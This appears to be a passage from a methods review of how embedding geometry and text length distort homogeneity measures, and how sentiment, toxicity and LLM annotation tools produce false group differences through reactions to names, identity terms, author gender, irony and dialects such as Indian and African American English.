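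With this correction, the asymmetry was no longer significant with any embedder. Measured in standard deviations of each monthly series, it fell from 3.96 to 1.09 with DeBERTa (p = 0.26), and was 0.44 with BGE and 0.08 with mpnet. These results alone are weak evidence against an asymmetry, because Liu calculated that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more. The test for a conservative shift alone is much more sensitive, and could reliably detect a shift half the size of the one Liu first reported. Over the full period, the shift was not significant with any of the three embedders. When Liu started the series in 2021 instead of 2019, a conservative shift appeared, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

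Liu withdrew the original claim in a revised version of the paper, which also describes a warning sign that Liu had reported in the first version but overlooked. About half of the 2,377 other dates Liu tested in place of ChatGPT's launch had produced a larger shift.

The corrected measure can still detect change. It shows that conservatives' and progressives' comments grew closer between 2019 and 2022, a period mostly before ChatGPT's release. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018. A length placebo never produced a distance above 0.001.

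### Growing answers and exposed studies

Longer texts caused the same error on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites. Measured with DeBERTa, answers on two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, by about 1.6 standard deviations on each. This is not good evidence that people were copying from a chatbot, because the answers had also grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and the length-only placebo rose by even more, 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations.

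The direction of the error also depended on the embedder. In these answers, H rose with length when measured with DeBERTa, stayed nearly flat with BGE, and fell with mpnet up to about 40 words. Length had strongly affected BGE on Reddit, so an embedder's behaviour on one kind of text isn't a reliable guide to its behaviour on another.

Liu and Shu also searched for other studies that measure homogenisation with embeddings, and rated how exposed 31 of them were to this error. They rated ten at medium risk or higher. Four of these were among the five studies that used language models not trained to compare sentences, including a 2024 study of whether language models describe social groups as homogeneous. The other six were among the 12 studies of change over time, and were exposed whatever embedder they used. Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of those 12 had adjusted its similarities for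 length. None of the remaining 14 studies, which compared texts from a single period using sentence embedders or commercial ones, was rated that high. The ratings are Liu and Shu's judgement of each study's methods. An exposed study's findings may still be right, which can be checked only with its data.

### How centring can reverse a result

Researchers often correct for anisotropy by *centring* the embeddings. They subtract the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding, which removes the part the texts share, and then compute cosine similarities from what is left. Liu and Shu tried centring on an experiment whose result is well supported.

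Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Stories in each AI condition resembled one another more than stories by people working alone did. In the one-idea condition, the increase was about 11% of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories.

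When Liu and Shu embedded the stories again, the AI-assisted ones looked less diverse than the others with all three embedders, even DeBERTa. After centring, they looked more diverse with all three.

An example with four stories shows how geometry causes the reversal. Suppose the average embedding of a collection is (10, 10). Two AI-assisted stories, at (11, 10) and (10, 11), lie close to that average and to each other. Two unaided stories, at (14, 12) and (12, 14), are twice as far apart.

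| | AI-assisted pair | Unaided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity before centring | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Embeddings after centring | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 2) and (2, 4) |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 0 | 0.8 |
| Squared distance, before and after | 2 | 8 |

Subtracting the average (*centring*) moves every story's vector by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. The harm comes from cosine similarity, which ignores length and so in effect scales every vector to length 1 (*renormalising*). The AI-assisted stories have short vectors after centring, so renormalising magnifies the small differences between them until they look like opposites.

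In the real data, AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, partly because they made up two thirds of the collection. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its condition, without renormalising, the original effect returned.

The same problem could affect biographies. If a language model gives group A its most typical biographies and group B more unusual ones, the embeddings of A's biographies will lie near the overall average. Centring could then make A look diverse and create an apparent homogeneity bias against B.

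### The hiring audit

Anisotropy also makes it hard to compare one embedder's bias with another's. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited six embedding models using 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav averaged the similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a higher average as a sign of less gender bias.

The model LaBSE scored 0.383 and E5-Base 0.776. E5's similarities are high for nearly everything, so the lower score is not good evidence that LaBSE separates men from women far more. Yadav warns against comparing the two model families for this reason.

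Comparisons within a model family were also unreliable. A version of E5-Base further trained by *knowledge distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate another's outputs, scored only 0.599, a highly significant drop. But when Yadav centred the embeddings or removed their leading directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

Centring can reverse a real effect, so the change of sign doesn't prove that the original difference was false. But the score has no baseline. Further training may have spread all the biographies apart, which would lower the similarity between men and women even if gender played no part. Comparing it with the similarity among men and among women would distinguish this general spread from a gender effect. Yadav still concludes that distillation increased bias, citing a second test in which the model preferred stereotyped sentences about professions.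 That test is less sensitive to the geometry of the embeddings, but its results were uneven, since the same model showed almost no preference for stereotyped sentences about race, while the original E5-Base did.

Yadav also corrected a statistical error that is easy to make with similarities. An earlier analysis had treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation, up to 290 million in one profession, and found a difference of 0.0046 to be overwhelmingly significant. But the pairs are not independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them. For example, 50 biographies form 1,225 pairs but provide only 50 independent observations.

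### Checks before reporting a score

Suppose a researcher finds an H of 0.71 for group A's biographies and 0.78 for group B's. Liu and Shu recommend reporting two other figures with these: the average similarity of unrelated texts, and the share of H that comes from each band of directions. If unrelated texts average 0.9, shared meaning can raise the score only a little. They also advise using an embedder trained for sentence similarity. BGE is one, but its scores still vary with text length, so it is also worth truncating some of the biographies to several lengths and recomputing H.

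The placebo needs no new embeddings. The researcher replaces each biography with a random one of similar length from the combined collection and recalculates the gap. If the placebo groups score 0.72 and 0.77, length alone can account for 0.05 of the 0.07 gap. This works only if the two groups overlap in length. If nearly all the long biographies are from group B, the replacements for group B's biographies will mostly be from group B too, so the placebo will keep the content it is supposed to remove. Length bands have the same problem, because each band needs enough texts from both groups.

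To correct for anisotropy, Liu and Shu prefer using squared distances from the group's average, computed within length bands, rather than centring and renormalising. If centred and uncentred measures disagree in sign, they recommend reporting both and finding out why before choosing.

The significance test also needs checking. In Liu and Shu's simulations with no real effect and no change in length, their test found a significant break in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%. A researcher with biographies can check for this by repeatedly splitting group A's texts in half at random and counting how often the test finds a difference between the halves. They can estimate the uncertainty of H with Yadav's approach, which resamples whole biographies rather than pairs.

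Finally, Liu and Shu recommend repeating the analysis with several embedders and, for trends, several starting dates. Liu's original result had appeared under several statistical designs, but all of them used the same DeBERTa similarities.

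## Sentiment analysers that react to names, identities and authors

A sentiment analyser can create a false difference between groups in two ways. It can score a text differently because the text mentions a group, for example by rating "My neighbour is a blind person" as more negative than "My neighbour is a tall person". It can also make more mistakes on texts by authors from one group, even when nothing in the texts indicates who wrote them.

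These faults need different checks. A researcher who suspects that a tool reacts to a group word can swap only that word and score the text again. Swapping words cannot reveal mistakes that depend on the author, because those come from the way people write. To find them, the researcher must compare the tool's error rates across groups, which requires texts by members of each group and a trustworthy label for each text.

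### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran the first large swapping test, in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 short sentences, from 11 templates. Each template has a slot for a person, and seven also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw Amanda in the market". The person slot is filled with one of 20 first names associated with African Americans, one of 20 associated with European Americans, or a phrase like "my sister" or "this man".

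They tested 219 systems from a competition on detecting emotion in tweets. Each system predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer's feelings were (*valence*). The teams ran their finished systems on the corpus without knowing its purpose, so they could not tune the systems to pass.

More than 75% of the systems consistently gave one gender or one race higher scores. The table shows how many systems had a statistically significant difference in each direction.

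| Prediction | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African-American names | Higher for European-American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

The results for race follow a stereotype. Most systems give higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African-American names, and higher joy scores to the others. The results for gender are more mixed.

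The differences were mostly small. Systems that showed a consistent difference had an average difference of 0.03 or less, although the largest for any single pair of sentences was 0.34. VADER's scale is twice as wide, so 0.03 corresponds to 0.06 on VADER's scale, the size of the error in the earlier biographies example.

A system can pass this kind of test by being erratic, even if its scores change with gender. On the four emotions, the systems without a significant difference still changed their scores by more than 0.04 on average when the gender changed, about twice as much as the other systems, but in no consistent direction. Most of these erratic systems were also poor at the original task of scoring tweets.

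Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not establish why the systems react to names. They also tested a simple baseline that learned only from the words in the competition's labelled tweets. Its scores for the two sets of names differed by less than 0.002, whereas the scores of some submitted systems differed by as much as 0.15 on valence. Many of those systems also used word embeddings and emotion dictionaries, which may have caused most of the reaction to names.

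### Words for age and disability

In the same year, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested 15 sentiment tools in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They took 121 sentences about ageing, such as "We live in a culture that deliberately hides and ignores older folks", from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". They report that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to score as positive.

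This figure means that the swap multiplied the ratio of positive to neutral labels by 1.66. The regression behind it has separate terms for different types of tool, so strictly the figure describes word-list tools that their developers had not validated on social media. For classifiers trained on labelled examples, the regression multiplies 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or practically no effect. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one at a time, four of the 15 were significantly more likely to rate the "young" sentences as positive.

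In a more sensitive experiment, Díaz and colleagues did find the effect in a trained classifier and traced it to the training data. They rebuilt the classifier from its original data, more than a million tweets labelled by their emoticons. Replacing "old" with "young" in 169 sentences raised the share classified as positive by 13.6 percentage points. After they removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word and retrained the classifier, the swap made a difference of only 1.2 points, or two of the 169 sentences. This remedy is simple, but developers can apply it only to words they have thought of in advance.

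Venkit and Wilson (2021) examined disability in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*. The sentences about the blind and the tall neighbour are theirs. TextBlob, a popular Python tool, gave the first −0.50 and the second 0. They also put four kinds of terms into neutral sentences such as "There was a … person at school" and averaged VADER's scores:

| Terms | VADER's average score |
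|---|---|
| Clinical terms for disabilities ("hearing loss", "depression") | −0.31 |
| Terms common on social media ("deaf", "autistic") | −0.18 |
| Terms for people without disabilities ("neurotypical") | 0.00 |
| Ordinary adjectives ("tall", "muscular") | 0.03 |

VADER scores only the words on its list, so the −0.31 comes entirely from the disability terms. Someone rating the word "depression" on its own has good reason to rate it as negative, but it is a mistake to treat a mention of the condition as a negative tone towards the person who has it.

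How much a single term changes a VADER score depends on the rest of the text. By VADER's formula, a term that lowers a neutral sentence's score to −0.31 has a rating of about −1.26. In a short biography whose other word ratings add up to 5, one mention of the term lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.69. In a long biography with ten words as positive as "good", one mention lowers it only from 0.980 to 0.977, because VADER's scores flatten out near 1. A test on single sentences can therefore greatly overstate the error in long, positive texts.

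DistilBERT, a trained classifier, reacted much more strongly. For "They are parents of a … child", its average score was −0.92 with clinical terms and 0.98 with ordinary adjectives, a difference of almost the full width of the scale. Its score reflects confidence in a label, so a group term that changes a text's label can move the score from one extreme to the other.

### Tests with more natural sentences

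Critics say template sentences are too simple and too unlike real text. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) instead had language models write the test sentences and reword them in several ways. They ran these and older tests on 14 sentiment models, chosen by number of downloads. A model fails a test case if changing the group changes the label or moves the score by more than 0.2.

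On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the models failed 4.7% of the gender cases and 7.2% of the race cases. On the new sentences written by ChatGPT, they failed 5.8% for gender, 11.2% for race, 11% for age and 20.5% for disability. Popular tools thus still react to group words seven years after Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study. The rates for different groups are hard to compare, because a case fails if any two of its versions get different results, so cases with more versions have more chances to fail. A disability case can have four versions (blind, deaf, autistic and wheelchair user), while a gender case has two.

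The results also depended on wording. Some models gave the same result for "he" and "she" in a sentence about a person who writes algorithms with ease, but the results for the two pronouns differed when the clauses were reordered. A tool that passes on one set of sentences may therefore fail on a paraphrase.

The language model that wrote the tests also introduced errors. For example, it had a Christian athlete train for a basketball tournament and a Muslim athlete train for a kabaddi tournament, so the sentences differed in more than religion. Kardkovács and colleagues removed 635 invalid cases by hand, after an automatic filter had discarded many more.

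### Language models as annotators

Researchers now often ask a language model to rate the texts. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) tested four small models on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. In sentences with the word "displeasing", the smallest model rated the emotion at 67 for men and 43 for women. The other three models' ratings for men and women differed by less than 5 points.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, wrote a male and a female version of each, and had the models choose from 26 emotions. They report gender bias in GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA, each of which chose at least one emotion significantly more often for one gender. They report no gender bias in GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek or TinyLLaMA.

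The study is weak evidence of bias. Only four of its 155 comparisons were significant, when about eight would be expected by chance alone. But the study does not prove that the models are fair either, because its test compared total counts and ignored the pairing of the captions. This made the test less sensitive, and opposite changes in different captions would cancel out.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to make Mistral less sensitive to gender. Telling it to disregard any gender bias did not help. Adding two examples in which a man and a woman felt the same emotions increased the number of significant differences from one to five. Further training on captions with swapped genders left no significant differences. A researcher who adds a fairness instruction to a rating prompt should therefore test whether it works.

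Törnberg (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, published in March. It covers 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and more than 4 million judgements. The models read short self-introductions such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." They then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, for example whether they were aggressive, intelligent or hireable. Törnberg compared the share of "yes" answers for Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic names with the share for White names.

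Eighteen of the 19 models rated texts with Black-associated names as more aggressive. The average gap was 0.012, or 12 extra "yes" answers per 1,000 texts, and the gap was statistically significant in only one model after correction for the number of tests. If each model were equally likely to show a gap in either direction, 18 or more would rate these texts as more aggressive only about once in 26,000 tries. But the 19 results were not independent, because the models were all tested on the same texts and the same 40 Black-associated names, and were trained on overlapping material. Their agreement is good evidence of a slight shared tendency with these names.

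Other gaps were larger. Black-associated names lowered the share of "yes" answers on self-discipline by 0.060, a significant drop in seven models, and at least 17 models rated each of the other three minority groups lower on it too. (Differences in dialect had far stronger effects than names.)

Some gaps favoured a minority group. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by 0.076 on average, and 18 rated them as less angry. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained the models against discrimination in hiring, which is easy to audit, and overcorrected. Because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the question, a researcher cannot assume that a model is harsher on minority groups and adjust every score by the same amount.

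The choice of names is a weakness of the study. Törnberg used an OpenAI embedding model to find the names most distinctive of each group, so a model with its own social associations helped pick the test names. Highly distinctive names may also provoke stronger reactions than typical ones. The list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, an Indian name, and the list of Black women's names includes Harriet, Bessie and Mable, which may suggest an older generation as much as a race.

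More recent models also react to the group a text is about. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human raters of hate speech. They used a statistical model that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the *severity* of the rater, meaning how high the rater sets the bar for calling something hateful:

log-odds of the more hateful of two neighbouring answers = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that answer

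Sachdeva and Boudol found that the language models differed from people in overall severity and in their sensitivity to the group a comment targets. If a model's severity is 0.2 lower for comments about group B than for comments about group A, it makes a differential error, because the odds of the more hateful answer are 22% higher for group B even when the comments are equally hateful.

### Posts labelled by their own authors

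Swapping tests do not show whether a tool is as accurate on men's writing as on women's. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, using 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 men and women on TalkLife, a social media platform where people share how they feel. Users tag each post with their mood and can state their gender. Each post in the study had one of 16 tags, such as "lonely", "furious" or "excited".

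Smirnov and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses, methods and significance thresholds in advance. This prevents researchers from picking the tools or moods with the most striking results. They registered two opposite hypotheses. Tools might do worse on women's posts, because women are underrepresented in training data, or on men's, because men tend to express emotion less and find it harder to describe.

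The study counted two kinds of mistake. A *valence error* is a positive label on a post with a negative tag, or the reverse. A *salience error* is a neutral label on a post with an emotional tag. The rate for each kind leaves out posts with the other kind of mistake. If a tool labels 100 of 300 sad posts negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive, the valence and salience error rates are each 100 out of 200, or 50%. The total error rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

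The preregistered part covered nine tools, including VADER and several trained classifiers. The valence error was significantly higher for men in all 18 cases, counting negative and positive posts separately for each tool. It was also higher for men in 43 of 45 cases when posts were grouped into five emotions, and in 115 of 144 when each mood tag was taken separately. Women's error rate was not significantly higher in any case.

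Nine language models, which were not in the preregistered plan, also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. Smirnov and colleagues ran the models on their own computers to protect users' privacy, so they could not test the large commercial ones.

The significance tests treat every post as independent, although the average user wrote about 12 of them, so the p-values overstate the certainty. All nine tools were also tested on the same posts, so if something unusual about this platform makes men's posts harder to score, it would affect every tool.

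Smirnov and colleagues therefore looked at a second dataset of 1,001 event descriptions, each with a known emotion. Five people read each description with the emotion word removed and guessed the emotion from a list of seven. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for descriptions written by men and 23.6% for those written by women (p = 0.001). That calculation counts the five guesses about each description as independent. Using the majority answer for each description instead, the error rates were 23.4% for men's and 18.2% for women's, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

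Human readers thus seem to have the same difficulty as the tools, and there are two possible explanations. The people who label training data may misread men's emotions, and the classifiers then learn their mistakes. Or men's texts may contain fewer clues, in which case no reader could do as well on them as on women's texts. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is correct, but the error is differential either way.

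The usual accuracy tests can hide this error because they compare a tool's labels with those of outside annotators. If the tool and the annotators both miss the same men's sadness, the test counts the tool as correct.

### The bias attribution factor

How large a false difference can such errors produce? Suppose the same fraction f of women's and men's posts express sadness. A tool misses a share e of the women's sad posts and a larger share, e + d, of the men's. It then finds sadness in f(1 − e) of the women's posts and f(1 − e − d) of the men's. Dividing the first by the second cancels f, and subtracting 1 gives the relative difference:

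bias attribution factor = (1 − e)/(1 − e − d) − 1

Suppose a tool misses 20% of women's sad posts (e = 0.20) and 8 percentage points more of men's (d = 0.08). If each group writes 1,000 posts, 300 of them sad, the tool finds 240 of the women's sad posts and 216 of the men's. A researcher would report 11% more sadness in the women's sample (0.80/0.72 − 1 = 0.11), although both groups wrote the same number of sad posts.

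The formula simplifies to d/(1 − e − d), so the same gap in errors produces a larger false difference when a tool is less accurate overall. If e is 0.50 and d is still 0.08, the false difference is 19%.

Smirnov and colleagues found that the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood tag, and reached about 50% in the worst combination. On average, it was highest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and lowest for "annoyed" (4%). For comparison, they cite a study that found sadness on US social media rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

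These percentages apply when one sample is all women and the other all men. Samples usually differ less in their share of women. If one is 60% women and the other 40%, the tool in the example finds 76.8% of the sad posts in the first and 75.2% in the second, a false difference of about 2%.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the tool wrongly labels 10% of the 700 other posts in each group as sad, the totals become 310 and 286, and the false difference shrinks from 11% to 8%. If false alarms are more common for one gender, the difference could grow, disappear or reverse.

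Average sentiment is even harder to predict. The tools missed both positive and negative emotions in men's posts, which makes their happy and sad posts look more neutral. These errors could largely cancel in the average if the sample had a balance of happy and sad posts, but if most posts were sad, men would look less unhappy than they are.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the example without false alarms, dividing 240 by 0.80 and 216 by 0.72 gives 300 for both groups. But the rates have to come from similar texts with reliable labels, which few researchers have.

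### Whose label should count?

All these error rates assume that the author's own label is correct. Smirnov and colleagues argue that people are best placed to describe their own emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support by showing how far outsiders' labels can be from the author's.

In one study, 123 social media users labelled 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the users' own labels was low to fair. On F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the user scored 0.32, those who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. If people read posts by users like themselves slightly better, a dataset whose annotators come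 mostly from one group could itself introduce differential error.

Authors' labels also have weaknesses. In the study by Li and colleagues, some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language, and others gave labels that looked careless, though nobody else can check them. A TalkLife tag records the user's mood, which the post may not express, as when a lonely user writes a cheerful joke. If men do this more often than women, or choose their tags less carefully, the error rate on their posts will be higher even if an analyser correctly identifies every emotion the text expresses. This objection applies less to the event descriptions, because their authors wrote about a particular emotion, and the gap between men and women appeared there as well.

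The right standard depends on what a study measures. If it measures how lonely men and women are, the natural standard is the writers' own accounts of their feelings, and a tool that misses men's loneliness gives the wrong answer however well it detects tone. If it measures whether a language model writes more coldly about one group than another, there is no author's feeling to recover, but readers can judge how the text treats its subject, preferably readers from more than one group. Li and colleagues likewise accept outside annotators for tasks such as detecting toxicity and hate speech.

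The errors on men's posts therefore matter most when a study scores human writing, for instance to compare a model's texts with those of real men and women. They may also matter when a model writes in the voice of a man or a woman. If it imitates a more reserved style for men, a sentiment tool could miss more of the emotion in those texts. Smirnov and colleagues did not test machine-written text.

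## Irony, indirect wording and culturally specific language

A sentiment analyser rates the tone of a text, but a researcher looking for prejudice wants to know the writer's attitude to a group. Tone often indicates attitude, since people tend to describe those they despise in unpleasant words. But a writer can also insult someone in pleasant words or use unpleasant words to defend them, and some words mean different things in different communities.

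### Five texts that a word list gets wrong

The table shows scores for five invented texts, calculated with VADER's formula, which turns the sum of a text's word ratings into a score between −1 and 1. The ratings for "great" and "horrible" are VADER's own, and the others are made up.

| Text | Rated words | Sum | Score | Actual attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, another one of them on the committee." | great 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.62 | Contempt |
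| "She is surprisingly articulate for someone from group B." | articulate 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.46 | Condescension |
| "It is horrible that the landlord refused her because of her race." | horrible −2.5, refused −1.5 | −4.0 | −0.72 | Sympathy |
| "Her new song is sick." | sick −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.46 | Admiration |
| A man greets his friends with a slur that their community has reclaimed | the slur −3.0 | −3.0 | −0.61 | Affection |

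The remark about the committee would score 0 without the word "great", so the sarcasm makes it look warmer. In the second text, "surprisingly" and "for someone from group B" are insulting because they imply that people from group B are rarely articulate. Neither has a rating here, so the sentence scores the same as "She is articulate".

The negative words in the third text are aimed at the landlord, but a word list adds them up regardless of their target. The list scores the last two texts wrongly because it has only one rating per word. Young people may use "sick" to mean "excellent", and members of a group may use a *reclaimed slur*, an old insult against them, as a term of pride or friendship.

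Trained classifiers and language models can use context, so they could in principle get all five right.

### Sentiment and regard

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced a separate measure of attitude called *regard*. A text shows positive regard if it leads readers to think well of the person or group it describes. One of their examples is "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", where XYZ stands for a member of some group. Its sentiment is negative, but its regard for XYZ is positive. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard for XYZ.

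To find out how often sentiment and regard differ, Sheng and colleagues had two early language models complete prompts such as "The woman was known for" and "The woman worked as". Three people then labelled 360 of the completions for both. The table shows the rank correlations for the 302 completions with a clear majority label.

| Comparison | Descriptions of a person's reputation | Descriptions of a person's job |
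|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentiment is a good substitute for regard in texts about what someone is known for, but a weaker one in texts about their job. Sentences about jobs contain few emotional words, and two popular analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The correlations between VADER's scores and regard may be too high, because Sheng and colleagues chose only completions that VADER had scored as positive or negative.

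Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise regard. On text from the language model GPT-2, it generally found wider gaps between groups in the share of negative texts than VADER did, and they warn that sentiment scores may understate bias. But they had only 212 sentences for training and 30 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was about 79%, with a margin of error of around 15 percentage points because the test set was so small.

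A regard classifier of this kind can still misclassify some sentences. The people who labelled the sentences saw "XYZ" in place of the group, which kept their prejudices out of the labels but also removed information they sometimes needed. For example, "XYZ was surprisingly articulate" may be a sincere compliment to a shy person or an insult to a whole group, and a reclaimed slur is friendly only when certain people use it.

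Regard also includes how society views a person's job. If a language model keeps giving group B disreputable jobs, a low regard score is a real finding. But if the researcher's prompt specified the job, the score may be low even if the model writes respectfully about the person.

### Irony and sarcasm

Older trained classifiers do little better on irony than methods that only count words. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), the multilingual classifier XLM-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.69 on ironic tweets and 0.79 on sarcastic posts, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for a method based on word frequencies.

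The first large language models did not solve the problem either. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SarcasmBench, a 2024 comparison in which eleven language models did worse than smaller models trained specifically to detect sarcasm. GPT-4 was the best of the eleven.

Some newer models do far better, at least when the sarcasm is clear. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 invented posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, far more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT.

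Small models that researchers can run on their own computers still perform poorly, though. Llama 3.2 3B agreed with the reference labels on only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts. Researchers therefore need to name the exact model they used for scoring, including its size.

The top results also come from an easy test. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, which removed the ambiguous cases. Two of these models had also written the posts, which may have favoured related models.

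Scores are lower on posts that combine text with an image. In *CFMS* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each identified sarcasm in Chinese posts with 77% accuracy. In English posts, GPT-4o reached 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72%. The models also had to interpret the image, so these results do not contradict Haman's, but they show that near-perfect scores on short invented posts may not carry over to other material.

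### Australian, Indian and British English

Sarcasm also depends on local expressions and references. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built a test from Google reviews and Reddit comments in three national varieties of English, which native speakers labelled. They trained nine models further on each variety and tested them on new texts from the same variety. The table gives the average F-score, where 1 is perfect.

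| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tasks, even after training on it. Inconsistent labels are unlikely to explain this, because when a second person relabelled 50 texts from each variety, agreement was slightly higher for Indian English than for Australian English on both sentiment and sarcasm.

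The averages don't show how much the models differed. Mistral Small averaged 0.91 on the sentiment of reviews across the three varieties, and Qwen2.5 only 0.45. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the problem may be smaller in newer models than the table suggests.

Srirag and colleagues also counted dialect features in some of the texts that Mistral misclassified. They found 97 in 90 Indian texts, but only 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. This suggests that dialect caused many of the errors, but does not prove it. They did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly, so Indian texts may contain more of them whether or not Mistral misclassifies them.

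Training on one variety of a language made Mistral worse at detecting sarcasm in the others. Training an analyser on extra examples from only one community may therefore widen the gap in accuracy between groups.

### African American English

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six tools on African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. VADER, TextBlob and the trained classifier Flair are sentiment analysers. Google's Perspective, the open-source Detoxify and a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased rate how toxic (rude or abusive) a text is.

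Researchers counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in 500 tweets, the subtitles of 634 film reviews on YouTube, and transcripts of 181 spoken interviews. They used Perspective, which scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and found the largest differences between texts with and without these expressions on Twitter. The highest-scoring fifth of tweets with none of the expressions had scores of 0.25 or more, compared with about 0.55 or more for tweets with at least one.

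Resende and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effect of the expressions from those of grammar and other vocabulary, including swear words. On tweets, the coefficient for the number of expressions was 0.22 with Perspective (compared with 0.86 for swear words), 0.18 with Detoxify and 0.09 with VADER's negative score. With Perspective, the effect was also significant for the film reviews (0.25) and the interviews (0.33). With the less biased version of Detoxify, the effect was significant for the reviews and interviews but not for tweets.

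Spelling can change a toxicity score. "I can't forget you" gets 0.04 from Perspective and 0.03 from Detoxify, whereas "Cant fuhgit you" gets 0.24 and 0.76. VADER gives both versions a negative score of 0 because neither contains a word on its list. It would also miss any warmth or hostility expressed in words it doesn't list, so its equal scores here are weak evidence of fairness.

In a final test, Resende and colleagues compared sentences with similar meanings but extreme and opposite scores. In 48% of the 568 pairs from the film reviews, the worse-scoring sentence contained more of the listed expressions, and in 37% it contained fewer. For the 243 pairs from the interviews, the figures were 77% and 12%.

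These percentages are only a rough guide. The test treated two sentences as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5, which is a loose threshold for many embedders. It also compared the number of expressions without adjusting for sentence length, and longer sentences have room for more of them.

The list is a poor marker of dialect. White interviewees used about 480 of its expressions per interview, more than the 434 that African American interviewees used, so it must include many that are common in everyone's speech.

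In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured errors more directly by collecting emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only labels from African Americans fluent in it. Among tweets that did not express anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, labelled 60% of those in African American English as angry, compared with 25% of the others. It would therefore show more anger in African American English even if neither group of tweets expressed any.

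The language model GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes overall, but in African American English it wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often and missed joy four times as often. Adding labelled examples to the prompt hardly changed the language models' overall accuracy.

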